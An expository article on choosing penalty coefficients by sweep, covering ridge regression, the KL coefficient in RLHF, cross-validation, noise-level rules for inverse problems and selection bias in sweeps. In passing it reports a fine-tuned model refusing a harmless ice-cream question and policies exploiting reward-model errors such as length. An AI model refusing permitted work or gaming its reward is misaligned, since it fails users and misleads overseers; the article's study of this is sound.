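# Choosing a penalty coefficient by sweep when the true objective cannot be observed

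## What a penalty coefficient does and why the training score cannot choose it

A penalty coefficient is a number that sets how heavily a penalty counts against a score while a model trains. A great many methods in statistics and machine learning share one form. They look for the model that maximises

score − λ × penalty,

where the score measures success at the task and the penalty measures something the practitioner wants to keep small, such as the size of the model's weights or its distance from an earlier version of itself. The coefficient λ is zero or positive. Training finds the model but does not find λ, which somebody has to fix beforehand. The usual method is a sweep: train one model at each of several values of λ, compare the results on some measure, and keep one. Whether the sweep lands on a good value depends mostly on that measure, and the measure nearest to hand, the score that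 training has just maximised, cannot do the job.

### Two penalised objectives

Ridge regression fits a linear prediction rule, in which every input variable gets a weight. Ordinary least squares picks the weights w that make the squared error on the data as small as possible. Ridge adds a charge for large weights:

minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where X holds the inputs, y the outcomes, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. (Minimising an error is the same as maximising its negative, so this fits the general form.) Hoerl and Kennard proposed the method in 1970, and Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, sets out what λ does to the fit. At λ = 0, with more data points than variables, the answer is ordinary least squares. As λ grows the weights shrink towards zero, fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary least. The estimates then vary less from one sample to the next,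 but they centre on the wrong value. That trade is often worth making. In a simulation with 100 data points and 54 variables, Hastie found the unpenalised weights unbiased but wildly scattered, and moderately shrunken ones much closer to the truth. Push λ far enough, though, and the rule ignores its inputs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant, fills the same form with different parts. The score comes from a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons which answers people prefer. In the usual recipe, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their numbers. Equal rewards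 mean an even chance; a lead of 2 means about 88%. The language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes π, then trains to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers, β is the usual symbol for the penalty coefficient, and the reference policy π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's. It is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the trained model than under the reference. It is measured in nats. It is 0 when the two models are identical, and it rises steeply when the trained model often writes answers the reference would almost never write.

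*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the best policy under this objective. The probability of an answer is its probability under the reference policy times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If two answers have rewards that differ by 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scored one by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A large coefficient therefore leaves the model close to the reference policy, with little gained from the human comparisons. A small one moves nearly all the probability onto whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

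Mukobi and colleagues give an example of what can happen with no KL penalty. They were testing their own alternative to RLHF, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring samples. With the coefficient at zero, the model answered a question about how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream by saying that the conversation violated community standards and could not continue. It gave the same answer, or a similar one, to nearly every hostile test question and to some harmless ones.

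A coefficient is large or small only relative to the scale of the score, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used KL coefficients as high as 500 because its reward was a negative mean squared error of large magnitude, whereas *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, found its best values near 0.01 and 0.02. A good coefficient from one project can't be reused in another without checking the reward scale, which is one reason people sweep.

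### Score, selection signal and true objective

It helps to distinguish three roles that a single number may play. The training score is what training maximises. The selection signal is what the practitioner uses to compare runs in a sweep. The true objective is what the practitioner wants, whether or not it can be measured.

In ridge regression, the true objective is usually accuracy on future cases. The training score is accuracy on the sample, and accuracy on held-out data is a sensible selection signal. In RLHF, the training score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for something like how useful people find the answers. Lambert describes it as correlated with real performance at best. The practitioner chooses the selection signal, and the sweep is meant to find where that signal peaks. The InstructGPT team used human ratings, which were poor for runs with a KL coefficient of 0 or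 2 and peaked in between.

How much a sweep can achieve depends on how the selection signal stands to the true objective.

Occasionally we can observe the true objective. Hastie wrote the rule that generated his simulated data, so he could compute the error on an infinite test set and find the λ that minimized it. In the better cases outside simulations, held-out data gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the true objective, as does cross-validation, which reuses one dataset for both fitting and testing. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) still describes a search over a validation set as the typical way to set λ. The sweep may then pick a slightly wrong value, but more held-out data will bring it closer to the best one.

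Choosing a coefficient is harder when the practitioner has only a different proxy, such as a second reward model or another language model acting as judge. That proxy can correct the training score only where the two have different errors. Sometimes the practitioner has only the training proxy, and must use the same score to train the model and to choose the coefficient, in place of the true objective.

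Whether a measurement samples the true objective or is only a proxy for it depends on the aim. The ratings from OpenAI's labellers were a noisy sample of the true objective if OpenAI wanted answers those labellers liked, but another proxy if it wanted answers that served the public. Lambert makes the general point that RLHF assumes labellers in a controlled setting want what users want.

### Why the training score always selects the weakest penalty

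Write S for the score and P for the penalty, and take two coefficients, λ₁ smaller than λ₂. Let run 1 maximise S − λ₁P and run 2 maximise S − λ₂P over the same set of possible models. Run 1 is the best there is at λ₁, so run 2 cannot beat it there, and the same holds the other way round at λ₂:

S₁ − λ₁P₁ ≥ S₂ − λ₁P₂

S₂ − λ₂P₂ ≥ S₁ − λ₂P₁

Add the two lines. The scores cancel, and what remains rearranges to

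(λ₂ − λ₁)(P₁ − P₂) ≥ 0.

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, P₁ is at least as large as P₂. The right-hand side of the first line, S₁ − S₂ ≥ λ₁(P₁ − P₂), is therefore zero or more. So the run with the smaller coefficient has at least as large a penalty term and at least as high an unpenalised score.

The argument does not depend on squared errors, linear models or what the penalty measures. *Consistent information criteria for regularized regression and loss-based learning problems* (2024) makes the comparison for a general loss and a general penalty. *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) proves the result for the lasso, a relative of ridge that penalises the absolute size of the weights. It also shows that raising the coefficient increases the training loss by at least the mean squared difference between the two sets of fitted values, so if two coefficients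 give different fitted values, the larger one has strictly worse training loss.

Training error is never higher at λ = 0 than at any other value, and the proxy reward is never lower at the smallest β than at larger ones. Barring ties, a sweep that selects on either score therefore picks the smallest coefficient in the grid. This choice reflects only where the grid stopped, and extending the grid downwards would lower it.

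A made-up one-variable ridge problem shows how far this can be from the right answer. The squared inputs sum to 10, the true weight is 0.5 and the noise has variance 1. The ridge estimate is then the least-squares estimate times 10/(10 + λ), which gives the following expected errors.

| λ | Expected rise in squared error on the training data | Expected squared error of the estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
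| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 2.24 | 0.164 |

The middle row is the best possible. Timmermans and Alvarez derive an equation for the optimal λ. With one variable, it is the noise variance divided by the square of the true weight, here 1/0.25 = 4. The analyst knows neither quantity and can't learn either by comparing training errors.

The two inequalities also limit how much the score can differ between runs. The second rearranges to S₁ − S₂ ≤ λ₂(P₁ − P₂), so the extra score per extra unit of penalty lies between λ₁ and λ₂. For RLHF runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, each additional nat of KL divergence brings between 0.01 and 0.02 of additional reward. These limits depend only on the coefficients, so they would be the same for an excellent reward model and a worthless one.

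The two opening inequalities hold only for error on the training sample, because that is the error the ridge fits minimised. The argument therefore does not apply to held-out error.

### When training falls short of the optimum

The proof assumes that each run reaches the exact maximum of its own objective. Real reinforcement learning does not. Suppose the two runs fall short of their maxima by a combined amount ε. The same addition then gives only

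P₁ ≥ P₂ − ε/(λ₂ − λ₁),

and for coefficients close together that is a weak constraint. With β values 0.05 apart and a combined shortfall of one unit of reward, the KL divergences could come out in the wrong order by as much as 20 nats.

Some sweeps follow the predicted pattern. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* compared coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500, and higher coefficients gave less KL divergence and smaller gains in the paper's measure of fit. Mukobi and colleagues found a quite different pattern in their RLHF baseline. The average reward was −2.86 with no KL penalty, barely better at 0.1 (−2.77), best at 0.2 (−1.85), and lower again at 0.4 (−2.13). They scored these runs with a companion reward model rather than the one used in training, but elsewhere in the paper the two models' scores track each other closely. They attribute the pattern to unstable training at low coefficients, which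 is plausible because 37% of the RLHF runs across their hyperparameter sweeps diverged and only 15% raised the reward at all.

A peak like the one at 0.2 shows that the optimiser needed a penalty of about that size to work properly. It is easily mistaken for the interior optimum that a sweep is meant to find, but it does not show which coefficient would produce the answers people like best. A steadier algorithm or a lower learning rate could move the peak towards zero even if the reward model stayed the same.

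### Why fresh prompts do not help

As in regression, one can set some prompts aside, have each trained model answer them, and score the answers with the reward model. This can show whether a policy has learned tricks specific to its training prompts, because its reward will then drop on new ones.

Scoring the runs on fresh prompts does not check the reward model. The reward can be written as r = u + e, where u is the true value of an answer and e is the reward model's error. Training can raise r by raising either u or e. In regression, a model overfits random noise in one sample, and the advantage disappears on a new sample because the noise is different. A reward model's errors are largely systematic. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score when the model repeats them. If the reward model overrates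 length on the training prompts, it will very likely do so on fresh ones too. The average reward on fresh prompts therefore estimates nearly the same quantity that training maximised, and apart from sampling noise it ranks the runs in nearly the same order, with the smallest β on top. Lambert similarly distinguishes overfitting, which appears as a gap between two measurements of the same task, from overoptimisation, in which the model really does improve on the proxy reward but gets worse on the true objective because the proxy is wrong.

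*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO, the established one, on summarising Reddit posts and on short dialogues, at a range of KL coefficients. On held-out prompts, the reward model scored the two about equally at a given KL divergence. (The reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the authors attribute to noise in training.) But when GPT-4o mini judged the same models' answers side by side, it favoured the new algorithm at every coefficient tested on both tasks. This is weak evidence that the new algorithm is better, because there were only 32 prompts per task, the confidence intervals were wide, and a language-model judge makes errors. If the judge was right, though, the held-out reward did not reflect the difference, and scoring more held-out prompts would only have given a more precise estimate of the same near-equal rewards.

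## Choosing with held-out data or a known noise level

Held-out cases in regression come with real outcomes that don't depend on any model, unlike a reward model's scores on fresh prompts. Statisticians have worked out how to use such outcomes to choose λ and how far the choice can fall short of the best one. In other problems, such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred one, nobody ever sees the true answer. Knowing how large the measurement errors are can largely take the place of held-out outcomes in these problems, and a theorem from 1984 limits what any rule can do without that knowledge.

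### Cross-validation

The simplest procedure is to hold out part of the data, fit one model to the rest for each value of λ, and keep the model with the lowest error on the held-out part. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace this to work in psychology from 1931. The procedure needs only one fit per coefficient, but the held-out cases are not used in fitting, and the chosen λ depends on which cases are held out.

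K-fold cross-validation uses every case for both purposes. Wu and Wang (2019), in *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression*, give the steps for the lasso, and they are the same for ridge regression:

1. Choose a grid of values of λ, and divide the data at random into K parts of about equal size, the folds. K is usually 5 or 10.
2. Set one fold aside and, for each λ, fit the model to the other K − 1.
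3. Measure the error of each fitted model on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same with every other fold, so that each case serves exactly once for testing.
5. For each λ, average the errors over all the cases, and choose the λ with the lowest average.
6. Fit the model once more, to all the data, with that λ.

Five values of λ and five folds take 25 fits and a final one. Suppose that such a sweep of a ridge penalty gives these errors, each with a standard error of 0.05 (the numbers are invented):

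| λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation error | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.45 |

The standard errors come from the spread between folds. If the five folds at λ = 1 had errors of 0.95, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.25, their standard deviation would be about 0.112, and dividing by √5 gives 0.05.

The lowest error is at λ = 1, so step 5 picks 1. Wu and Wang describe a common alternative, the one-standard-error rule, which takes the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. The limit here is 1.10 + 0.05 = 1.15. The error is 1.13 at λ = 10 and far above the limit at λ = 100, so the rule picks 10. The reasoning is that the error curve is an estimate, so if the data can hardly separate two models, one may as well use the simpler one. In Wu and Wang's plotted lasso example, the two choices predict about equally well, but the one-standard-error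 model uses notably fewer variables.

The rule is less like a significance test than it looks. Both coefficients are tested on the same folds, so a fold full of hard cases raises both errors, and the data may determine the difference of 0.03 more precisely than a standard error of 0.05 suggests. The standard error is also unreliable. Arlot and Celisse report a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution, and estimates that ignore the correlation between test errors can be much too small. The rule is better read as a preference for strong penalties, with a rough limit on how much they may increase the estimated error. That preference makes most sense when a penalty that is too weak would do more damage than one that is too strong.

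Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every case a fold of its own. With n cases that would mean n fits per coefficient, but for ridge regression there is a shortcut. The fitted values are My, where the matrix M depends on the inputs and on λ but not on the outcomes y. The error that case i would have had in a fit without it equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − M_ii, so one fit is enough. Generalised cross-validation replaces the separate M_ii with their average, tr(M)/n:

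GCV(λ) = (‖y − My‖²/n) / (1 − tr(M)/n)².

The trace tr(M), the sum of the M_ii, is the effective number of parameters. It equals the number of variables at λ = 0 and falls towards zero as λ grows. With 100 cases, a fit with 20 effective parameters and a training error of 1.00 has a GCV score of 1.56. A stiffer fit with 10 effective parameters and a training error of 1.10 has a score of 1.36, and is preferred because its score is lower.

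Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on nearly the whole sample, so it estimates each model's error with very little bias. But according to Arlot and Celisse, Breiman and Spector observed in 1992 that ten-fold cross-validation chose better models, even though leave-one-out gave the best estimates of error. A sweep only has to rank the top candidates correctly, and a bias they all share doesn't change their ranking.

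### How close the chosen run comes to the best

A short calculation shows how much a single held-out set can guarantee. Take N runs, all finished before anyone looks at the n held-out cases, and suppose that the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1. Write L_j for the true loss of run j, which is its average over the whole population of cases, and L̂_j for its average over the held-out ones. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value. For any single run it gives

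P(|L̂_j − L_j| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

The chance that at least one of the N runs strays by more than t is at most N times that. Set 2N exp(−2nt²) equal to a small probability δ and solve:

t = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every held-out average is within t of the true loss it estimates. The sweep chose its run for having the lowest held-out average, so

L_chosen ≤ L̂_chosen + t ≤ L̂_best + t ≤ L_best + 2t.

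The chosen run is therefore within 2√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) of the best run in the sweep. For 20 runs, 10,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.037. (The winner's own held-out score tends to be a little too good, but the bound allows for that.)

The number of candidates has little effect on the bound because it enters through a logarithm. With 200 runs instead of 20, the bound rises only to 0.042. The number of cases has a larger effect, and using 2,500 instead of 10,000 doubles the bound to 0.073. These are worst-case figures. A real sweep usually does better because its runs are evaluated on the same cases and tend to do poorly on the same ones, which Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account.

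The union bound over N candidates does not apply if λ can take any value in an interval. For that case, Feng and Simon (2019), in *An analysis of the cost of hyper-parameter selection via split-sample validation*, assume that the fitted predictions change smoothly with the penalty coefficients. Choosing J coefficients with n_V held-out cases then adds error roughly of order J/n_V, ignoring logarithms, plus a cross term that depends on how good the best available model is. In an ordinary parametric model, tuning one more penalty coefficient adds about as much error as adding one more parameter. Their result for cross-validation is weaker than the one for a single split, and it covers the average of the K fitted models. They note that covering the final refit in step 6 would require further assumptions.

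In *The Risk of Machine Learning*, Abadie and Kasy (2017) consider estimating many means jointly, such as the effects of many neighbourhoods on children's later earnings. They compare a λ chosen from the data with the best fixed λ, which only someone who knew the truth could pick. When there are many means, the data-driven choice has expected squared error close to that of the best fixed λ, whatever the true means are. They contrast this with known negative results for problems with only a few parameters.

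All of this assumes that the held-out loss averages to the true objective. Cross-validation satisfies this assumption almost exactly when the cases are independent draws from the population of interest. Arlot and Celisse show that the expected held-out error equals the true expected error of a model trained on the smaller training sample, so the only bias in five-fold cross-validation comes from fitting to 80% of the data.

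The assumption can fail even when the outcomes are real. If successive observations are similar, as daily temperatures are, a random split leaves near-copies of each test case in the training set. Cross-validation then favours models that fit those near-copies too closely. One remedy that Arlot and Celisse describe is to drop from the training set every observation within some distance of the test case, so that the remaining observations are almost independent of it.

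Failure of another sort comes from measuring the wrong thing. Suppose that the held-out loss of run j averages to L_j + b_j instead of L_j. The same chain of inequalities now gives

L_chosen ≤ L_best + 2t + (b_best − b_chosen).

If the bias b is the same for every run, it does not affect which run is chosen, so a judge can be equally harsh on all of them without causing an error. Differences in b between runs can change the choice, and increasing the number of held-out cases n does not reduce them. Suppose the best run has a true and measured loss of 0.20, while another has a true loss of 0.30 but a measured loss of 0.15. With ten thousand held-out cases, the sweep will probably select the worse run, and with ten million it almost certainly will. In an RLHF sweep scored by the training reward model, b is likely to favor the runs with the smallest β most.

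### Prediction and finding the true variables

A measure can be unbiased and still measure the wrong goal. The lasso sets many weights exactly to zero, and analysts often use it to find out which variables matter. Choosing λ by cross-validation does not work well for this purpose.

The simplest version of the lasso shows why. Suppose an analyst has 100 separate estimates, each with normal noise of variance 1. The true effect is 5 for ten of them and zero for the other ninety. The lasso sets estimates within λ of zero to zero and moves the rest towards zero by λ. The expected results are as follows.

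| λ | Useless variables kept, of 90 | Real variables kept, of 10 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.14 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 99 |

The middle row, λ = 1.14, has the lowest squared error of any fixed λ, but it keeps 23 variables that have no effect. At λ = 3 almost all of the useless variables are gone, but the lasso also shrinks the estimate of every real effect by 3, and the total error is nearly as high as with no penalty. Selecting λ by squared error gives a value near 1.14, and more held-out data only brings it closer.

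The same conflict appears in the theory of variable selection. Shao proved in 1993 that leave-one-out and several other forms of cross-validation are inconsistent for choosing variables in linear regression if they train on a fixed share of the data. As the sample grows, they find all the true variables, but the probability that they also keep useless ones does not go to zero. Arlot and Celisse, who describe this result, give the remedy, which is to train on a share of the data that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows and test on the rest. Useless variables harm predictions more when the training sample is small, so the harm shows up in the test error. But the small training sample also makes predictions worse overall, so the remedy does not suit someone whose goal is good predictions.

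Yang proved in 2005 that, in regression, no selection procedure can both identify the true model with a probability that tends to one and predict at the best possible worst-case rate.

A sparser model may sacrifice much less in practice than in the table. In *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)*, Lim and Yu (2015) fitted the lasso to each set of K − 1 folds and compared the resulting predictions. Their method looks for a penalty stronger than the cross-validated one at which these predictions agree best, relative to their size. In simulations with correlated variables, it often removed a large part of the false positives and lost few of the true variables. On two real data sets, from neuroscience and cell biology, its models were less than half the size of the cross-validated ones and predicted about as well. The held-out error was nearly flat over a range of λ in which the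 selected variables changed a great deal, so it was little help in choosing them.

Two older criteria differ in the same way. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is designed to select a model that predicts well. It starts with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, and subtracts 1 for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is designed to select the true model. It instead subtracts half of ln n for each parameter, which is about 4.6 when the number of cases, n, is 10,000.

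### Using a known noise level

Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) estimates a model's error from the training data alone, provided the noise is normal and its variance σ² is known. For ridge regression, the estimate is the squared training error plus 2σ² tr(M), up to a constant that is the same for every λ. In the earlier one-variable ridge problem, the training error rose by 0, 0.29 and 2.24 at λ = 0, 4 and 40. The added term is 2, 1.43 and 0.40 at those values, so the sums are 2.00, 1.71 and 2.64. On average, then, the corrected training error is lowest at the best value, λ = 4.

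The theoretical choice of λ for the lasso also depends on the noise level, σ. Wu and Wang explain that λ should be just large enough to exceed, with high probability, the largest correlation that pure noise produces with any of the p input variables. For normal noise and standardised inputs, this gives a λ proportional to σ√(ln p/n). But σ is usually unknown, and it is hard to estimate when there are more variables than cases. The scaled lasso fits the model, estimates σ from the residuals, adjusts λ in proportion and fits again, repeating until the estimate and λ stop changing. The square-root lasso replaces the squared error with its square root, so the right λ no longer depends on σ.

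A known noise level is most valuable in inverse problems, which aim to recover an unknown x from an indirect measurement y = Tx + noise. T might be the blurring of a photograph or the passage of X-rays through a body. Many such problems are ill-posed, which means that tiny changes in the data can produce huge changes in the solution. A simple example is calculating a car's velocity from a record of its position. A position error that oscillates at 10,000 radians per second with an amplitude of one millimetre becomes a velocity error with an amplitude of 10 metres per second. Held-out measurements don't help much here because they test Tx rather than x, and the smooth and oscillating velocity records predict positions within a millimetre of each other.

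The usual remedy is Tikhonov regularisation, another name for the ridge penalty, which minimises ‖Tx − y‖² + λ‖x‖². *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) explains how Morozov's discrepancy principle chooses λ. The true solution has a residual, the distance between Tx and y, equal to the size of the noise, η, so there is no reason to ask for a closer fit than that. The principle therefore selects the largest λ for which the residual is at most τη, where τ is a constant slightly above 1. In practice, one starts with a large λ and lowers it step by step until the residual is small enough.

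A small invented example has three unknowns, each truly equal to 1, and an instrument that multiplies them by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The measurement errors are 0.006, 0 and 0.008, so η = 0.01, and the readings are 1.006, 0.1 and 0.018. Simply dividing back gives 1.006, 1 and 1.8, because the third division magnifies the error a hundredfold. With the penalty, the results are these:

| λ | Residual | Distance from the true solution |
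|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.84 |
| 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

With τ = 1.1, the residual must be at most 0.011. As λ decreases, the first value that meets this limit is 0.0001, which is the best in the table by a wide margin. Without the noise level to set a stopping point, minimizing the residual would have led to λ = 0.

The principle depends on an accurate value of η. An analyst who took η to be 0.1 would stop at λ = 0.01, at a distance of 1.10 from the truth. One who took it to be 0.001 would continue to λ = 0.000001, where the distance is 0.78. Even a correct η does not guarantee a good result in a single case. If the third error had been −0.008 instead of 0.008, the principle would have stopped at λ = 0.001, with a distance of 0.99, whereas using no penalty would have given 0.80.

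Its guarantee for Tikhonov regularisation is that the recovered solution approaches the true one as η goes to zero. However, convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and η alone gives no bound on the remaining error. Bounding that error requires an assumption about the true solution, usually that it is smooth to some degree. Under one standard smoothness assumption, the best possible worst-case error shrinks like the square root of η, so cutting the error tenfold takes measurements a hundred times as accurate.

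### Bakushinskii's result

Analysts often do not know η and want a rule that uses only the data. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) divides rules for choosing the coefficient into those that use only the noise level, those that use the noise level and the data, like Morozov's, and those that use only the data, which the field calls heuristic. A theorem from Bakushinskii's *Remarks on the choice of regularization parameter from quasioptimality and relation tests* (1984) explains the name. In an ill-posed problem, no rule that uses only the noisy data can converge for every possible sequence of noise. The literature calls this the Bakushinskii veto.

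Here, a rule converges if the solution it recovers approaches the true one whenever the noise goes to zero, whatever form the noise takes. The proof that no data-only rule converges in this sense is by contradiction, and *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto* (Becker, 2010) condenses it into a few lines.

Suppose first that the data are exact, y = Tx. They then also count as data with noise of size at most η, for every positive η. The rule does not use η, so it returns the same solution for every η. That solution can approach x as η goes to zero only if it equals x, so a convergent rule must invert exact data perfectly.

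Suppose other solutions x₁, x₂, x₃, … have exact data y₁, y₂, y₃, … that approach y. By the first step, the rule turns each y_n into x_n. But y_n is also a noisy version of y, with noise that goes to zero, so by assumption the rule's answers must approach x. Therefore x_n approaches x whenever y_n approaches y. This is false in an ill-posed problem, so no such rule can exist. For example, the rippling position records come as close as one likes to a smooth record, while their velocities stay far from the smooth record's velocity.

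The same data can have two explanations. In the small example, the instrument would produce the readings 1.006, 0.1 and 0.018 with no error if the unknowns were 1.006, 1 and 1.8. An analyst who knows that the error is about 0.01 has reason to distrust the 1.8. If the error level is unknown, no analysis of these three readings alone can show whether the 1.8 is real or a result of error.

### Rules that work when the noise is rough

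People still use data-only rules, often with good results. The quasi-optimality rule goes through a decreasing grid of λ and picks the value where the solution changes least from one grid point to the next. The L-curve rule minimises the product of the residual and the size of the solution. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* explains that these rules in effect roughly estimate the noise level from the residual.

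They can succeed because the proof of the veto needs noisy data that some other solution could have produced exactly. Many instruments smooth their input, as blur removes sharp grain from a photograph, so their exact data are smooth. Random measurement error is usually rough, so the noisy data usually match no possible solution. In that case the recovered solution grows without limit as λ goes to zero, and a rule can detect this growth without using η.

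*Convergence analysis of minimization-based noise level-free parameter choice rules* (Kindermann, 2011) proved this for a class of rules that choose λ by minimising some function of the data. These rules converge if the noise satisfies a qualitative condition, and further assumptions about the true solution give the rate of convergence. Later work extended the approach to other penalties, and *Convergence of Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Convex Tikhonov Regularisation* (2019) stresses that convergence also depends on restrictions on the noise there. These restrictions are not always mild. For normal noise, the condition for quasi-optimality holds with probability one in some moderately ill-posed problems but fails in comparable severely ill-posed ones.

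This is consistent with Bakushinskii's theorem, which concerns the worst case over all noise. The analyst no longer needs to know how large the noise is, but does need to know or assume what kind of noise it is, and the data cannot fully confirm that either.

In the small example, which falls outside the favourable conditions, quasi-optimality picks λ = 0.00001 on a grid from 0.01 down to 0.000001 in factors of ten, at a distance of 0.64 from the truth. When the grid is extended to 0.0000001, it picks 0.000001, at a distance of 0.78. With only three unknowns, the solution converges as λ goes to zero instead of growing without limit, so the smallest change is always near the bottom of the grid. Strictly speaking, the veto does not cover finite-dimensional problems like this one, but *Regularization of Inverse Problems* adds that a data-only rule that converges in such problems has to depend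 on the number of dimensions.

Becker found that the veto does not always carry over to random noise with no fixed upper limit on its size, though many people had assumed it did. An equivalent holds for some classes of probability distributions, but for others there are data-only methods that converge. Random noise also causes problems for Morozov's discrepancy principle. The usual idealised model of white noise puts an equal amount of error into each of infinitely many directions, so the residual can be infinite, and there is then no finite value to compare with η.

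An analyst who can repeat the measurement can also average the results. The average is more accurate than any single measurement, and the spread between the repeats shows how large the remaining error is. *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto* proves that the average and the spread are enough for convergence to the true solution even when the noise distribution is unknown, provided the measurements are independent, identically distributed and unbiased.

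The most important condition in these theorems is that the measurements are unbiased. If a detector always reads 2% high, the spread between repeated measurements doesn't reveal the error. None of the theorems applies directly to RLHF, which is not a linear inverse problem, but a reward model is more like a miscalibrated detector than a noisy one, because it gives the same answer the same score every time. A version of Morozov's principle for RLHF would need a bound on the reward error from a source other than the reward model.

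## How far the best score in a sweep overstates the run

The held-out score of the highest-scoring run in a sweep can be too high on average, even when the score is unbiased for every run. Each score is the run's true value plus an error that depends on which cases are in the held-out set. The top run usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because its error raised its score.

*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that the highest score in a sweep is, on average, either too high or exactly right for the run that earned it. The highest score is never below the score of the run with the highest true value, so on average it is at least that true value. The true value of the selected run can't be higher than that.

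How much too high depends on the number of runs, N, and the standard error of each score, σ. Suppose that the errors Z₁, …, Z_N are normal with mean zero. For any positive number t,

exp(t·E[max Z]) ≤ E[exp(t·max Z)] ≤ N·exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest exponential with the sum of all N, each of which averages exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Z] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ. So

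E[max Z] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

The winner's error is at most the largest error in the sweep, so a bound on the largest error also limits how much the winning score overstates the winner's true value. This holds whatever the true values are, even if the errors are not independent.

If the runs are all equally good and their errors are independent, the winner is the run with the largest error, and we can calculate the overstatement exactly. The last column uses a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which is about what 200 prompts give for a win rate near 50%.

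| Runs | Expected overstatement | Upper bound | Overstatement if σ = 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | 5.4 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ | 8.8 |

With ten runs, then, the winner looks about 5.4 points better than it is, even though there was nothing to choose between them.

Real sweeps usually overstate the winner's score by less than this, because the runs share their held-out cases. If the errors of the ten runs have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the winner's overstatement relative to the rest halves to 2.7 points, and the shared part of the error averages out to zero.

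### An inflated score and a wrong choice

A practitioner who selects a run by its noisy score may report a score that is too high, and may also keep a worse run than another in the sweep. Two runs with independent errors and a standard error of 3.5 points show how differently these two problems behave.

| True lead of the better run | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance of choosing the worse run | Average loss from the choice |
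|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 21% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.2 |

An inflated score is often harmless to someone who only wants a good coefficient, because the best score overstates its run most when all the runs are equally good, and then any choice is as good as another. The expected loss from choosing the wrong run is largest when the best run has a moderate lead, which is big enough to matter but small enough for noise to reverse.

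The overstatement matters when comparing the winners of two sweeps. In *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, Guan (2018) gives the example of one method with a single tuning parameter and a best validation error of 0.10, and another with five tuning parameters and a best error of 0.06. The second sweep may have covered far more settings, so its best error may understate the true error by more, and the second method could still be the worse of the two.

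### How large the effects are in practice

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often tuning ends with a wrong choice. They reanalysed seven large collections of tuning experiments that recorded both validation and test performance. At any point in a search, the leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. They define overtuning as the final leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader during the search. They divide this by the largest improvement in test error that any leader achieved over the first setting tried. A value of 0.1 means that the final choice lost a tenth of that improvement, and a value above 1 means that it is worse than the first setting.

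About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the gain. About 10% ended up worse than where they started. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001, because the ratio of loss to gain would be unstable there. The shares vary widely between collections. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half of their searches. These results probably overstate overtuning a little, because the lowest of several noisy test errors is likely to be low partly by chance.

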